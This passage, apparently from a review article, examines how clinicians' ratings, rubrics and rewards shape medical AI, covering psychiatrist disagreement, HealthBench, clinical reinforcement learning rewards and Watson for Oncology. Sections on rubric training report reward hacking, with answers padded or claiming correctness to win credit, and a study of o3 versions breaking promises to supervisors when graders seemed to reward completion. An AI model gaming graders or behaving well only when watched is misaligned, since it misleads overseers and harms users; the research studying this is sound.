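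The abstract also overstates how much suicide differs from the other categories. Answers about hallucinations had the largest mean deviation, at 0.602 points, although the abstract says that answers about suicide and self-harm divided the raters most. The mean deviation was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.022), but with 36 answers in each category, the exact order means little.

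Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three raters cannot represent psychiatry. Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so the study can't show how often they would have given the same answer a different score a second time.

### A score that combined two questions

The boundaries factor covers how clearly an answer explains the model's limits and whether it recommends professional help when needed. Rater C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), while Rater A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. In the interview, C explained that an answer could score highly only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

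Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 for this factor, which is worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as raters scoring low when others scored high, but C's generally lower scores would be enough to produce a negative alpha. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never ranked two answers in opposite orders. The researchers also report that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4, but this is only slightly above C's overall rate of 92%.

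The rubric contributed to this split by combining two questions in one score. Level 2 is for answers that have no disclaimer and also overstep into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. An answer that never mentions being from an AI but sensibly recommends a psychiatrist partly fits both levels. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed closely on two yes-or-no items, one for whether the answer says it comes from an AI and one for whether it recommends professional care. They would still have disagreed about how much the AI reminder matters, but that is a dispute about values, which the researchers could have asked about directly.

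Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which in this rubric describes a partial disclaimer in a slightly bossy answer. Neither rater saw such an answer. Training on averaged scores would push a model towards the answers with the highest average, not towards a midpoint between A and C. C's mean score was about 3.6 on the 28 answers to which C did not give a 2, presumably because many contained the reminder. Adding the reminder every time would therefore raise the three-rater average by about half a point, unless A or B marked it down. The model would learn to include the reminder to satisfy C, even though A did not require it.

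### Agreement among doctors on narrower criteria

OpenAI used narrower criteria in HealthBench, a public test of medical conversations that it released in 2025. TechRound reports that the test contains 5,000 conversations, which OpenAI prepared with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for the answers, each of which adds up to 10 points or carries a penalty. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

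*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether answers met one of 34 shared criteria. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Agreement between pairs of doctors ranged from 55% to 75%, and GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another.

Much of this agreement could be due to chance. The doctors marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people who did so at random would disagree on 35% of them. Two doctors disagreed on 22% on average, so their agreement beyond chance was about 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pooled reliability of the psychiatrists' scores was 0.27. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but narrower criteria evidently did not bring the doctors close to consensus.

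Differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation. This figure reflects only how lenient each doctor was in general, so it doesn't rule out clashing clinical philosophies. In Jafari and colleagues' study, raters B and C differed by 1.4 points on boundaries, but a measure of general leniency would barely distinguish them because their overall averages were similar (3.76 and 3.64). Each HealthBench doctor made about ten judgements per criterion on average, so researchers could check whether some doctors are consistently strict about particular criteria.

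Borgohain and Mariathas also found that when a conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty in the medicine itself made no difference. Developers can address missing context and ambiguous wording, so fuller conversations might reduce disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

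Clinicians also often disagreed when using OMNI, a grading tool from October 2026. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the tool's developers reviewed 69 publications and consulted 23 specialists to define ten qualities, such as accuracy, safety and recognising uncertainty. Fifteen clinicians then used its four-point scales to grade 250 items, 200 from AI systems and 50 from physicians on Reddit. Pairs of clinicians gave the same score between 31% and 53% of the time, depending on what they were rating, compared with 25% if they had chosen scores at random. Agreement rose to between 59% and 80% when the researchers merged neighbouring scores, so many of the disagreements were small.

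### Clinicians who helped to retrain ChatGPT

OpenAI used clinicians to change a model as well as to test one. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, over several months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the model's answers, and advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired behaviour and reviewed its definitions with outside experts. For instance, if a user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the model should take the fear seriously without confirming the belief.

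OpenAI measured the change in three ways. Clinicians compared the new GPT-5 model with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 answers, automated tests compared the new model with an earlier GPT-5, and OpenAI estimated the change in real use.

| Conversations about | Fewer undesired answers, by clinicians' ratings | Answers that followed the guides, by automated tests | Fewer answers that broke the guides in real use |
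|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | from 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | from 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | from 50% to 97% | about 80% |

The automated tests score answers against the same guides that OpenAI used to teach the model, so large gains on them are unsurprising. The clinicians' ratings are stronger evidence, but the raters belonged to the network that helped define good answers, and OpenAI does not report whether the same people did both jobs. OpenAI also had no comparison model trained without clinicians, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from them. None of the figures measures whether users got help or came to less harm.

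The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. If they judged half of the answers desirable, 74% agreement would give a chance-corrected score of about 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI has continued to use clinicians, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes a global network of physicians who review answers, identify failures and develop criteria.

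### Averaging disagreement or preserving it

A model has to give some answer, so developers often average experts' ratings and treat the disagreement as noise that a larger panel would reduce. By the standard formula, the average of 32 psychiatrists' ratings on boundaries would have a reliability of 0.75, which counts as excellent. That would mean only that another 32 psychiatrists of the same sort would produce a similar average.

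Jafari and colleagues argue that the average of experts' ratings can represent a clinical approach that none of them holds, and that choosing it is a policy decision that helps some people and harms others. A strict standard may drive away people who have no other support, while a loose one may fail someone in a crisis. They recommend that experts declare their outlook before rating and that developers keep ratings from different outlooks separate. They also recommend cautious behaviour or human review where experts strongly disagree. The developers of a crisis line could give more weight to experts whose outlook suits it, but a general chatbot is not used in one fixed setting. They did not test any of these proposals.

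Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because experts might merely conform and there may be no correct answer to find. As Rater B told them, "There's no blood test for a good response." But discussion can reveal that two people are answering different questions, as with boundaries, and the question can be fixed without anyone giving up a clinical philosophy.

Neither side can settle the matter from a single round of ratings. Developers could show each expert some of the same answers again a month later. If C's scores changed at random, averaging would be reasonable. If they stayed the same, the developers could ask C why. C might believe that reminders make users more likely to see a professional, which a trial could test. C might also want the reminder even if it had no effect on behaviour, believing that users deserve to know what they are talking to. Neither more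 ratings nor separate labels can decide that question. Somebody has to choose how the chatbot behaves, and they should say openly whose view they adopted.

### When a model writes the rubric

Doctors' time is expensive, so language models wrote most of the rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' study. The researchers gave GPT-4o or o3-mini a reference answer, which stood in for expert guidance, and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. To test the effect of this substitution, they trained the same small model in several ways on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and scored each version on 1,000 others using doctors' criteria.

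| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers for the model to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The human-written rubrics did no better than rubrics a model derived from reference answers, even though the test used criteria of the same kind as the human-written ones, which should have given them an advantage. The 1.1-point difference between them may well be chance. Removing the reference answers lowered the score by 3.9 points, so the expert knowledge seems to have mattered more than who turned it into a checklist. A doctor with a spare hour might contribute more by writing several good answers than by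 assigning points for one.

### Points without better answers

A rubric that ranks ordinary answers well may still fail as a reward, because training reinforces whatever earns points. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. They then had three leading language models regrade the answers against the same rubrics.

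The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the regraders on 83% of medical criteria before training. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that this judge newly marked as satisfied in each answer. In medicine, all three regraders rejected 39% of these criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger judge, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15% and 21%.

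In about a third of the false credits, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that did only one. Rubric writers should split a criterion that can cause this error, such as "recommends a blood test and explains why", in two. In other cases, the judge inferred a statement the answer never made, or accepted an answer for being on roughly the right topic. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder way to gain undeserved credit, in which answers claim to be correct and the judge rewards the claim.

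Better judging did not solve the whole problem. Even with the strong judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models that judged without it preferred the original's. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the rubric weights were positive, and most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for containing something, so adding material could earn points but not lose them. This pattern fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory of incomplete objectives, which predicts that a system will sacrifice the qualities its objective leaves out.

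*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same problem in clinical consultations. Rubric training raised a small medical model's score for covering the required content by 5 points. Its score for appropriateness, which used physicians' criteria, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting value. The same judge gave both scores, so the contrast comes from the criteria rather than the judge. Two other language models compared the answers without a rubric and also preferred the version without rubric training, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

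Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Experts could help with this by trying to write a bad answer that earns full marks, since a model will probably find any loophole during training that a doctor can find in ten minutes.

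### Following the grader's wishes

A model can exploit a grader without representing it, because training reinforces whatever scored well. A more capable model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to separate the two cases. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the second copy's said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete the task. If only its developers' wishes guided the model, the first copy should break the promise less often than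 the second.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also favored the grader's supposed preferences more on average, though the strength of the trend varied.

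These were intermediate versions, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave, and the tests did not involve medical advice. But the results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader than to the people the grader is supposed to represent. If the same happened with a psychiatrist's rubric, a chatbot could earn high marks from psychiatrists by following the rubric in every test, yet stop following it when nothing suggested that anyone was grading.

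### Grading models that outscore the graders

Models soon scored higher than doctors on criteria that doctors had written. An OpenAI chart shows GPT-4o scoring 32.0% on HealthBench and GPT-5 scoring 67.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 were already scoring above doctors in 2025.

OpenAI followed in 2026 with a harder test, HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, paperwork and medical research. About a third of its examples come from doctors who looked for the models' weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 43.7 for doctors' own answers, written with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT built for clinicians. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached a length-adjusted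 score of 63.4, according to the software company Vellum.

These scores show that models' answers now meet more of the doctors' written criteria than doctors' answers do. Part of this advantage may come from consistency, as with Goldberg's formulas. But a model will also gain points for repeating a mistaken belief from the medical literature if the doctors who wrote the criteria share it, and it will get no points for a correct insight that none of them thought of.

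Doctors can still recognise a good answer that they could not have written. But the doctors' own errors matter more as the model improves. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers contain a serious mistake, and that doctors catch half of these but also object to 2% of the sound answers. About two thirds of their objections will then be wrong. Developers who trained on those objections without checking them would mostly be changing answers that were already sound.

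The Decoder reports that before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate, or all but about 28. This is reassuring about mistakes that a doctor would notice, but it doesn't estimate how many mistakes the doctors missed. With a score this high, the same test could barely show that the next model is better.

Experts' grading is more informative when they write down something checkable, such as the correct sources, before they see an answer. In 355 of OpenAI's examples, three doctors independently specified the correct sources, and the system cited those sources more often than other doctors did. Developers could also put known errors in some answers and measure how many the reviewers catch. If a model gives better advice than its reviewers, the remaining test is whether patients who use it do better than patients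 who don't.

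## Case reports: clinicians who changed what a model was trained to do

In a few medical projects, clinicians changed the training data, the target or the reward rather than only grading the model's answers, and the developers recorded the results. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*. They built HACHI, a system in which a language model searches doctors' notes for predictors, and clinicians and data scientists review what it finds.

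The language model proposes yes-or-no questions about a patient, such as whether the note mentions a loss of consciousness, and answers them from the notes. A simple formula adds up the weighted answers. The system goes through the questions in turn and replaces one whenever another gives a higher AUC on held-out patients. The team then reviews the questions and the patients the formula got wrong, and changes the instructions, data or method for the next round. Each review took one or two hours.

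### Head injuries in children

The first project concerned children who come to an emergency department after a blow to the head. A CT scan can reveal a brain injury, but its radiation can cause cancer, so doctors want to scan only the children who need it. One emergency paediatrician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists worked on a formula to guide that decision. They began with data on 400 children who had a brain injury and 400 who did not, from two campuses of one Californian children's hospital, and limited the formula to five questions.

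| Round | Problem the team had found | What it changed | AUC | Uninjured children cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Nothing yet | 0.92 | 48% |
| 2 | Leaked scan results, and a question about how doctors write notes | Removed children with earlier scan results, and required questions about the patient | 0.90 | 62% |
| 3 | A normal consciousness score raised the predicted risk | Rejected weights with an unexpected sign | 0.90 | 75% |
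| 4 | Poor results at one campus | Gave the two campuses equal weight | 0.91 | 81% |

The last column applies when the formula catches about 91% of the injured children.

The first formula looked excellent, but one of its questions was whether the note mentioned a brain bleed, which doctors usually discover from a scan. The team found that many children had arrived from another hospital with a diagnosis already made. Another question was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of consciousness, regardless of the score. This is a workflow artefact because the answer depends on what staff wrote down rather than on the child's condition.

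Removing the children with earlier results lowered the AUC but made the task the right one, because doctors need to recognise brain injuries in children who have not had a scan.

After round 3, the AUC was 0.93 at the Oakland campus and only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland supplied three quarters of the children, and its trauma centre receives more severe cases. Loss of consciousness was a strong sign of brain injury there but a weak one at Mission Bay. When the team weighted the campuses equally, the AUC at Mission Bay rose to 0.80 and Oakland's stayed the same. This changed the objective, because errors at Mission Bay now counted about three times as much relative to errors at Oakland as they had before. But Mission Bay contributed few children, so part of the gain could be chance.

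The search was guided by AUC in every round. AUC measures ranking across all thresholds, but doctors use head injury rules at a threshold that misses almost no injured children. At the setting in the table, the final HACHI formula missed about one injured child in eleven. The standard rule, PECARN, caught 94% of the injured children and cleared 56% of those without injuries. HACHI cleared 81%, but its confidence interval runs from 55% to 88%, and many doctors would not accept the extra missed injuries. The team could have told the system to clear as many children as possible while missing almost no injuries.

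### A rule against surprises

The most questionable change came before round 3, when the data scientists suggested rejecting any question whose weight had the opposite sign from the one a language model predicted on clinical grounds. A normal consciousness score in a child aged two or older had raised the predicted risk, which made no clinical sense.

This rule is defensible because a wrong sign can do far more damage than an imprecise weight. But a weight's sign also depends on which other questions are in the formula, so an unexpected sign is not necessarily an error and can even be a useful clue. In the pneumonia project, asthma's seemingly protective effect pointed to the role of intensive care, which a program that silently dropped asthma would have hidden. The language model's expectations may also contain mistakes from the medical literature.

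The team handled a later surprise better. The final formula included a question about whether the child had a head injury, which seemed pointless because almost every child had one. The team read the language model's answers and found that about 5% of cases lacked a reliable history, for instance because nobody saw the injury happen. HACHI could likewise flag an unexpected sign for a person to investigate.

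### Kidney injury after surgery

In the second project, an anaesthetist, a data analyst and two data scientists predicted which adults would develop a kidney injury within a week of general surgery. They used 800 patients who developed one and 800 who did not, and allowed ten questions. They also tested the formulas on patients from a later period.

| Formula | AUC, January 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
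|---|---|---|
| Round 1: patient characteristics only | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Round 2: surgical factors added | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Round 3: more precise definitions | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One-off list of 30 factors | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The big improvement came when the team pointed out that the type of operation often matters more than the patient's characteristics. The original instructions had told the language model to consider only the patient, so the clinicians were partly correcting the project's own mistake. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise in round 3 to more precise definitions, but there was no such rise in the later patients. Precise definitions may still be worthwhile, since doctors are more likely to agree on the answer to a precise question.

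It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the clinicians. No comparison group ran the same number of rounds without them, and the data or the method changed along with the advice. The one-off list was meant to represent an expert who names risk factors once and never revises them, but the researchers got it from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors. They also credit most ideas to the whole team. A data scientist might have noticed the brain bleed problem, but explaining why Oakland's patients were different probably took local knowledge. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have gotten different results. A fair test would give several teams the same data and let only some of them consult clinicians.

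No one questioned the target in any of the recorded rounds. The team defined kidney injury by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and included only patients who had a creatinine test after surgery. If doctors mostly test patients they are worried about, the data have the selective labels problem. About three quarters of the injuries were of the mildest grade, so a formula that predicts these injuries overall may not be the best for predicting kidney failure.

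### Penalties for unsafe sepsis treatment

A doctor given a prediction still chooses the treatment, but some reinforcement learning systems recommend a dose, and that dose can depend on the reward used in training. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of survival with a low dose and 82% with a high dose, but survivors need organ support for 3 days after the low dose and 8 days after the high one. A system rewarded for survival would recommend the high dose. If the reward were instead the number of days alive without organ support over 28 days, with deaths counted as zero, it would recommend the low dose, which gives an average of 20 days compared with 16.4 for the high dose.

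The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2018 as a proof of concept. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it works. The developers trained it on records from 17,083 intensive care patients, which they divided into four-hour blocks. For each block, the system assigns the patient to one of 750 groups and suggests a dose of each treatment. Its reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if not, and there were no intermediate rewards.

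Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, added clinicians' views on how patients should be treated over the course of their care. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four unsafe decisions, then counted how often doctors had made them.

| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which doctors made the decision |
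|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume: no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

They then subtracted 30 points from the reward for every unsafe decision and retrained the system. Doctors had made 21,489 such decisions in the records. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, and the retrained one recommended 18,929 and chose low doses of vasopressors more often. Retraining cut the system's unsafe recommendations by only about 6%, even though Festor and colleagues describe these decisions as obviously dangerous. The 12% reduction they stress is relative to the doctors' decisions.

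One reason may be that a large enough expected benefit can outweigh the penalty. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) report in *MEDR* that the original reward was 100 points for survival and −100 for death. On that scale, each percentage point added to the chance of survival is worth 2 points, so the system would accept a 30-point penalty for any dose that seemed to raise that chance by more than 15 percentage points. The 750 groups may also be too coarse to separate every patient with very low blood pressure from similar patients without it. Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that developers should not express absolute clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because optimisation can trade them off against other rewards. Developers could instead block the forbidden doses outright.

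Blocking would make sense only if the rules were right, and doctors broke two of them more than half the time. Festor and colleagues found that patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to be less ill in other ways, so their doctors may have tolerated it deliberately. Other patients may have been dying, or may have needed high blood pressure because of a brain condition. The study did not examine whether patients did worse after the "unsafe" decisions. It shows that the new system, which was penalized for breaking the clinicians' rules, follows them more closely.

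### A reward for time off the ventilator

Clinicians had more influence over the reward in IntelliLung, a European project with 15 medical and technical partners that recommends ventilator settings. Earlier systems had aimed mainly at survival, including DeepVent, which Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained to promote survival at 90 days. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, object that death depends heavily on the underlying disease and is therefore a poor measure of ventilation. Together with clinicians, they chose ventilator-free days as the main goal and selected seven measurements to keep within safe ranges. The reward for each hour is

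r = (weighted share of measurements in range) − 1 + w × (ventilator-free days / 30)

The limit can also be 28 days, and w sets how much the last term counts. The −1 is meant to stop the system from keeping patients on the ventilator to collect points for good readings.

Even the definition of a ventilator-free day contains a value judgement. Some researchers give a score of zero to anyone who dies within the period. IntelliLung instead counts the days between leaving the ventilator and death, which distinguishes patients who die after coming off the ventilator from those who die on it. Someone who comes off after 5 days and dies on day 20 scores 15, the same as someone who comes off after 15 days and survives.

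The formula also has a loophole. When all seven measurements are in range, the first two terms cancel, and every further hour on the ventilator adds a bonus. Yousuf and colleagues argue that the bonus does not encourage delay because it shrinks to zero as ventilation approaches the limit. But it shrinks so slowly that, with their discount of 1% an hour, seven days of ventilation for such a patient yields about three times as much reward as one day. The system's values were lower for longer stays on average, so the problem may be limited to the most stable patients, who are also the most likely to be ready to come off the ventilator.

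Yousuf and colleagues also tested a reward that combined the safe ranges with 100 points for survival and −100 for death. The values the system learned had almost no correlation with how often patients were in range (0.04), compared with 0.37 for the ventilator-free-days reward. Both rewards included the clinicians' ranges, but in the first, the points for survival and death outweighed them. A clinician who approves a list of reward terms should therefore ask how large each one is. The two rewards did equally well on the project's primary aim of shorter ventilation, since the learned values had a correlation of −0.33 with length of stay under both.

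The discrete version of the system can choose only combinations of settings that appear in the records, 1,870 out of a possible 26,880. This rules out dangerous combinations that clinicians avoid, but also any good ones they never tried.

Another team's clinically informed reward, described in *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024), favours improvements in blood oxygen saturation and penalises aggressive settings. In IntelliLung, a rise in saturation from 95% to 98% lowers the score because the safe range ends at 96%, but a reward for rising saturation would treat the same change as an improvement.

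### The same records with a different reward

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) provide the clearest comparison of rewards in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*. They trained two systems to recommend hourly doses of painkillers and sedatives, using the same algorithm and data from 47,144 intensive care stays. One system's reward counted only pain, while the other's also counted death up to 30 days after discharge and gave it ten times the weight of pain.

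Both policies were associated with less pain. But death was more likely among patients whose doctors had acted more like the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.12) and less likely among those whose doctors had acted more like the other policy (−0.32). Romero-Hernández and Camara traced the difference to how the two policies treated people with many other illnesses. A pain specialist asked to improve the pain-only reward might have refined the pain scale without noticing the missing term.

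Xu and colleagues take the opposite view of late deaths. They argue that a system should be judged only on what it controls, and that penalising it for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly teach it that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice may depend on the drug. A sedative's effects can outlast the hospital stay, but many later deaths are unrelated to the dose.

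Developers have also begun to use language models to write or infer the reward. In Xu and colleagues' method, a language model selects the important measurements, clinicians check its choices and reasons, and the model writes the reward as code. The reward includes a penalty for each dose, and systems trained on it tended to recommend lower doses than systems trained on hand-written rewards. For sepsis, the best version of the method scored −12.4, a hand-written reward based on organ failure −13.1, and a survival reward −45.3. The first two scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the method was not clearly better than the better hand-written reward. Another language model wrote the reward used for scoring, which probably favoured systems trained on similar physiological signals.

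In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) derived the reward from doctors' discharge summaries. A language model used the summaries to rate each patient's stay from 1, for death after a rapid and possibly avoidable decline, to 5, for survival with a good recovery. The researchers then fitted a reward that gave higher totals to better-rated stays. The resulting system recommended minimal treatment for less ill patients and moderate fluids with selective vasopressors for sicker ones, while systems trained on survival favoured more aggressive treatment.

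Three clinicians checked 150 summaries and agreed with the language model almost as well as with one another (0.91 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect). High agreement was fairly easy to reach, because every patient rated 1 or 2 had died and every patient rated 3 to 5 had survived. The agreement also shows only that the model rates summaries as clinicians do. The people who wrote the summaries knew how each stay had ended and were partly describing their own team's care, so any excuses or blind spots could affect the reward.

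Tan and colleagues found that patients whose treatment was closer to their system's advice had more days without organ support and received less medication. The link with survival was about the same as for a system trained with a survival reward. But this kind of comparison favours any system that recommends little treatment. A system that never recommended vasopressors would agree most with doctors about patients who did not need them, and those patients usually recover. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for what doctors noticed later. Romero-Hernández and Camara's correlations have the same weakness.

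Zhao concludes that if small changes in a reward produce very different policies, the researchers have "discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". Clinicians can then help by examining patients for whom two rewards lead to different recommended doses, which is easier than judging the reward formulas.

### Watson for Oncology and one hospital's judgement

IBM's Watson for Oncology learned which cancer treatments to recommend largely from specialists at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They trained it on many invented cases, specifying the treatment they preferred for each. In 2018, the news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In one test case, an invented lung cancer patient was bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

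Hospitals in other countries compared Watson's advice with the treatments chosen by their own multidisciplinary teams of specialists, and agreement varied widely. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists agreement of 93% for breast cancer at an Indian hospital and 56% for cervical cancer in a Thai study. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reviews studies in which agreement for breast cancer alone ranged from 23% to 93%. Agreement was lower for patients over about 70 and for cancers that had spread.

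Many of the disagreements had nonmedical causes. In China, some patients refused a recommended treatment because their insurance would not pay for it, and Watson recommended a class of breast cancer drugs that regulators there had not yet approved. The New York specialists may have been right about their own patients, but their prestige did not make their judgement a suitable training target for a hospital with different drugs and budgets.

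The agreement rates also depend on how researchers count. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* that Watson sorted treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended". In *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) counted a team's choice as agreement if it fell into either of the first two categories. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* describes a lung cancer program that agreed with recorded treatments in 57% of cases when only exact matches counted and 79% when partial matches counted too.

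### A tool that predicts a team's decision

A newer cancer tool learned from a hospital team's real treatment decisions. Thavanesan, Naiseh and colleagues (2025), in *Oesophageal cancer multi-disciplinary tool*, trained models on data from 953 patients in Southampton to predict whether the team would choose surgery alone, surgery after chemotherapy, surgery after chemoradiotherapy, or palliative care. For palliative patients, a second model predicted the type of treatment and a third predicted survival.

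Seventeen people, including clinicians, computer scientists and patient representatives, took part in the co-design. They asked for explanations of each prediction and raised concerns about bias, responsibility and the training of junior doctors. In response, the developers added explanations, survival graphs and a display that directs the team to cases where the tool's confidence is lowest. These changes concerned how people would use the tool, which was still trained to predict the team's past decisions.

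That target fits poorly with the reasons for building the tool. Thavanesan and colleagues cite evidence that British cancer teams have two or three minutes for each case, and describe the teams' decisions as sometimes inconsistent and potentially suboptimal. A model trained on those decisions can make them faster and more consistent, but it can't learn which were mistakes. It also can't recommend treatments missing from its training data. The developers left out the newer immunotherapies, as well as chemoradiotherapy without surgery, which too few patients had received.

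The main model did nearly as well on 978 patients in Oxford as in Southampton, with an average AUC of 0.89 compared with up to 0.91. This is good evidence that it learned more than one team's habits. But British teams follow the same national guidelines, so the result would look similar if both hospitals made the same mistake. Predictions of the choice of palliative treatment transferred less well, with the best average AUC falling from 0.82 to 0.74.

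The tool's comparison of treatments could mislead its users. For a palliative patient, it shows predicted survival under the recommended treatment beside a curve for an alternative the user selects. Patients who received palliative chemotherapy lived longest, with a median of about 11 months, but teams tend to offer chemotherapy to fitter patients. The model can account only for patient differences recorded in its data, so the gap between the curves partly reflects whom doctors chose to treat, as with asthma and pneumonia. In Southampton, patients who received only a stent to keep the oesophagus open outlived those who received only supportive care, but in Oxford the stent patients fared worse. A stent is unlikely to work so differently in two English cities, so the two teams were probably choosing different patients for it.

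### What agreement with a team proves

Suppose each patient has one best treatment, and the team finds it for 80% of them. If a system agrees with the team 90% of the time, it could be right for anywhere between 70% and 90% of patients. It reaches 90% if it is right in every disagreement and 70% if the team is. In general,

|system's accuracy − team's accuracy| ≤ 1 − agreement

High agreement therefore shows that a system is about as good as the team, but not whether the team is good. This may be enough for a hospital that wants to save its specialists' time on routine cases. High agreement can't show that the system improves treatment, because any improvement has to come from cases where the system and the team disagree.

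Agreement means even less if the team sees the advice first. With OncoDoc2, a program that applies breast cancer guidelines, agreement was 73% when the team worked without it and 93% with it. We can't tell from the agreement rate whether the team corrected its mistakes or deferred to the program.

In two studies of colorectal cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived longer than those whose treatment didn't. But treatment matched the advice less often when the cancer was advanced, which also shortened survival, so the matching patients may have lived longer because they were less ill. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning which teams see the advice, then comparing all patients in the two groups, whether or not their treatment matched it.

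## Field studies of development teams at work

A published account of a model usually gives the final target and leaves out the discussions that led to it. Some researchers have therefore sat in on development meetings for months or years, noting who proposed each change and who could refuse it. These studies can help explain how competent people end up with a poor target, but not how often that happens, because most cover only one or two organisations. They also rarely show whether a different decision would have served patients or job applicants better, because usually nobody built the alternative.

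### Physicians' assumptions in a migraine system

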